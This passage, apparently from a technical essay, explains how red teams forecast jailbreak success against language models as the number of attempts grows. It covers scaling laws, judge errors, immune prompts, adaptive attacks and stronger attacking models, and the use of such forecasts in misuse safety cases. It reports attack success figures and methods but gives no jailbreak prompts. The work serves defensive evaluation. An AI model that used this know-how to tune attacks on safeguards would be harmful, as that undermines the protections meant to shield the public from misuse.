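Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, suggest another way for a power law to fail. They consider the lowest p in the population. If some prompts have a p arbitrarily close to zero, the unbroken share falls as a power law. If every prompt has at least some minimum p, then even the hardest must break at a steady rate, and for large N

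$$1-\text{ASR@}N \;\approx\; C\,N^{-\nu}\,e^{-\mu N}.$$

Here ν corresponds to α, and μ is close to the minimum p when that minimum is small. When μ is zero, the expression reduces to the power law.

A minimum per-attempt success probability p can be too small to notice in the test and still greatly change the forecast. If 20% of prompts are unbroken after 100 attempts and ν is 0.5, the forecast for prompts still unbroken after 1,000 attempts is 6.3% with no minimum and about 1% with a minimum p of 0.2%.

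Halder and colleagues found the power law when they sampled replies to unmodified harmful requests. When they added text designed to weaken a model's refusals, the unbroken share on Llama-3.2-3B fell much faster, consistent with the exponential term. They attribute this to the attack being strong enough to make even the safest prompts slightly vulnerable. A stronger model, which they call GPT-Turbo-4.5, still roughly followed a power law under attack.

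Biroli saw a late exponential phase too, but attributed it to the single hardest prompt in a finite set, because the phase began later in larger sets. A true minimum for the whole population would not keep shifting as the set grew.

The two accounts can both be right, because they concern different attacks. Biroli's attack adds random noise, and Biroli says the theory does not describe attacks that search for effective wording, the kind Halder and colleagues used. Repeating their experiment with several sizes of prompt set would settle the question by showing whether the exponential phase moves.

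A judge's false positives can also create a minimum and turn the curve exponential, which seems to have happened in Biroli's experiment. On Qwen2.5-3B, the exponential phase began after about 100 attempts when Granite Guardian judged the replies. When the stricter HarmBench classifier judged the same replies, the phase had not begun by 10,000 attempts, and the fitted curve suggests it would begin at around 20,000.

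Biroli also labelled 500 of the replies by hand, without seeing the judges' verdicts. Only 14% of the replies flagged by Granite Guardian were harmful, compared with 79% of those flagged by the HarmBench classifier. On the 20 hardest prompts, Biroli checked 97 successes that only Granite Guardian had recorded, and 2 were harmful. These 20 prompts determine the late part of the curve, so the Granite forecasts there mainly predict how often Granite Guardian flags harmless replies.

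The stricter judge has the opposite fault, since it missed most of the harmful replies that Granite Guardian caught. Of the 96 replies checked that both judges had passed, Biroli considered 3 harmful. If that rate holds across the nearly four million replies that both passed, the judges together missed about four times as many harmful replies as they caught. Three replies are a weak basis for that estimate, but it is a reason to be careful about calling any of these curves a forecast of real harm rather than of what a particular judge will flag.

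### What zero successes can establish

As with retests after a patch, n failures in a row give a 95% upper limit of about 3/n on the success probability p, so 100 failures give a limit of 3%. Zhang and colleagues report a limit of 3.6% for 100 attempts with no successes because they use a two-sided interval, which allows only a 2.5% chance of error at the upper end.

This limit is of very little use for predicting attack success at larger budgets. A prompt with p = 3% has a 95% chance of breaking in the next 100 attempts, so 100 failures do not rule out a break soon afterwards. To show with 95% confidence that a prompt has less than a 5% chance of breaking within N attempts, a team needs almost 60N failures in a row. For an attacker with 1,000 attempts, that means nearly 60,000 failures on one prompt.

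Results from the rest of the pool help estimate p for a surviving prompt. In the Beta example, a prompt that has survived 100 attempts has an expected p of 0.48%, far below the 3% limit, but this estimate is only as accurate as the Beta assumption.

Some prompts might never break (p = 0), for instance because a filter always blocks a certain phrase. Feng and colleagues extend their model to allow for this. They treat a fraction π of the pool as immune and draw p for the rest from a Beta distribution. ASR@N then levels off at 1 − π, whereas with a plain Beta distribution it always approaches 100%.

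π is difficult to estimate. The table compares the Beta example with a pool in which 10% of prompts are immune and the rest follow a Beta distribution with α = 0.75 and β = 6.

| Attempts per prompt | Broken, no immune prompts | Broken, 10% immune |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 45% | 47% |
| 100 | 80% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 93% | 88% |
| 10,000 | 98% | 90% |

A team that made 100 attempts on each of 100 prompts could not tell these two pools apart, even though one has five times as many unbroken prompts as the other after 10,000 attempts per prompt.

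More testing can narrow the possible range of p, but it can't show that p is zero. If 20 prompts remained and each had a p of one in 10,000, the team would need 1,500 attempts on each prompt for a 95% chance of seeing at least one break among them. If none broke, the prompts could still have a p of one in a million. The cautious choice is to forecast as if no prompt were immune, unless there is a known mechanism that blocks the request every time.

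Some formulas include a ceiling on attack success. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* relates attack success to the attacker's computing resources with a saturating exponential, a curve that rises quickly and then levels off. If the fitted curve levels off below 100%, a forecast from it implies that the remaining prompts would never succeed, however much computing the attacker used, when they may only be very hard.

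Allowing for immune prompts does not fix a bad fit either. Zhang and colleagues fitted a Beta distribution with an immune group to their own results. Some behaviours broke on nearly every attempt, many broke rarely and a large share never broke, and no single Beta distribution has that shape. The fitted curve did not match the success rate they had measured at 100 attempts, so they made no forecast beyond that point. They used a simpler fitting method than SABER's, but they attribute the poor fit to the assumed distribution. Feng and colleagues found signs of the same problem in their own data, where the Beta distribution passed a statistical test in only 9 of the 12 combinations.

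A forecast should at least reproduce the data it came from. A harder check is to fit the curve to the first 20 attempts and see whether it predicts the result at 100. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) applies a larger version of this check to rare model behaviour in general, comparing predictions made from 1 to 100 attempts per problem with a withheld set of 10,000. A red team could do the same for a small random sample of its prompts, which would take far fewer attempts than testing every prompt that many times.

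### New attacks and stronger attackers

All these methods assume that later attempts will be like the earlier ones, so a forecast applies only to the attack the team tested.

*Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) ran 30 attacks against 10 models with the same judge. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest mean attack success rate, at 9%, and half of the attacks never succeeded against it. But one attack succeeded 82% of the time and another 51%. If a team had tested only some of the 15 attacks that failed, it could have extended its curve to a million attempts without any sign that a different attack would succeed 82% of the time.

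The difference can be even larger when attackers adapt to a particular defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) examined a defence with a reported ASR of 2% on a standard benchmark of fixed attacks. An attack that searched for weaknesses in that defence succeeded 96% of the time in the same setting. A confidence interval around the 2% could not have covered the higher rate, because it describes only chance variation in the benchmark's attacks.

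A familiar attack can also become more effective when a more capable model runs it. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025) tested more than 500 pairs of attacking and target models, using automated attacks that imitate human red-teamers. Attack success depended on the gap in general capability between attacker and target, and followed an S-shaped curve. It was high when the attacker was more capable and dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker.

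On a logistic (S-shaped) curve, equal increases in the attacker's capability multiply the odds of success by the same factor. Suppose each new generation of attacking model multiplies them by five. Against an unchanged target, an attack that succeeds 1% of the time today would succeed about 5% of the time after one generation, 20% after two and 56% after three, so a forecast based on today's 1% would hold only until the first new generation.

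A widening capability gap between target and attacker can also lower the success rate. This happens when a developer tests every new model with the same old attacking model. The new model does resist that attacker better, but real attackers will have moved to newer models too. To find out whether the new model also resists real attackers better, the developer has to upgrade the attacking model along with the target.

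The S-shaped curve may give a rough forecast of how well a stronger attacker would do with a known attack method, although some models did not follow the trend. It cannot be used to forecast the effect of an untried method, because stronger methods shifted the whole curve.

### Using a forecast in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is below a stated level. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through one for a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The case uses a forecast but also prepares for the forecast being wrong.

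The developer gives a red team a set of harmful requests and tracks how many each member has got the assistant to answer as they spend more time getting past the safeguards. It then combines these curves and extends them into a smooth trend that shows how much time the safeguards would add to a harmful project. Suppose a project needs 60 answers, and without safeguards a novice could get three a day and finish in 20 days. If getting past the safeguards takes another 40 days, the project takes 60 days, and anyone who would have given up before then is no longer a threat.

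The red team can take the requests in any order, so it can start with the easiest. Clymer and colleagues consider this cautious, since a real misuser needs particular answers in a particular order. It is cautious for the early part of the curve, where picking easy requests makes the safeguards look weaker. By the end of the curve, only the hard requests are left, so a developer who extends that slope to requests outside the test set will overestimate how long they take. This is the same mistake as predicting that 38% of fresh prompts will break when the true figure is 80%.

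Clymer and colleagues warn that this extrapolation is difficult and recommend continuous testing to reduce reliance on it. Their red team keeps working after release and can use any jailbreak that appears online or on the black market, as a misuser could. They say a developer that tests only occasionally should extrapolate more conservatively to account for the gaps between tests.

For the worst case, they simulate a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes the safeguards useless, rather than relying on the curve, and calculate how long the risk takes to cross the developer's limit. In their example it takes three months, because a novice needs a long time to complete a harmful project even with the assistant's full help. The developer has committed to strengthening the safeguards or restricting access within one month of a warning, so it would act in time.

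This argument depends on the kind of harm. If a misuser could do serious damage with a few answers in a few days, a one-month response would be much too slow, and Clymer and colleagues leave that case open. They also chose the one-month response arbitrarily, and the three months come from example settings in a model they call highly uncertain.

Their division of labour seems right for forecasts of ASR@N too. These forecasts can help estimate the present risk from known attacks, but the claim that risk will stay acceptable next month should rest on how quickly the developer would notice and respond to a new attack.

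A forecast can also help the developer notice when more prompts break than expected. In the Beta example, about 20 of 100 prompts survive the first 100 attempts, and about 6 of those should break in the next 100. If 12 break, the developer should look for the cause, because the probability of seeing that many or more by chance is below 1%.

Nguyen and colleagues ask researchers to publish their test conditions, the records of individual attempts and the failure rates at several budgets. For a forecast, a red team should report:

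- the quantity it is forecasting, including whether it applies to survivors, the original pool or fresh prompts, and for which attack, model version, judge and sampling settings;
- the number of attempts and successes for every prompt, with the unbroken ones included, and the rule for stopping;
- the fitted distribution, how well it matches the measured ASR@N, and how well a fit to the early attempts predicts the later ones;
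- the forecast under at least one other plausible distribution, with and without immune prompts, since the gap between them is often wider than any single confidence interval;
- a human check of the judge on the hardest prompts, where false successes do the most damage;
- the events that would make the forecast obsolete, such as a patch, a new attack method or a more capable attacking model.
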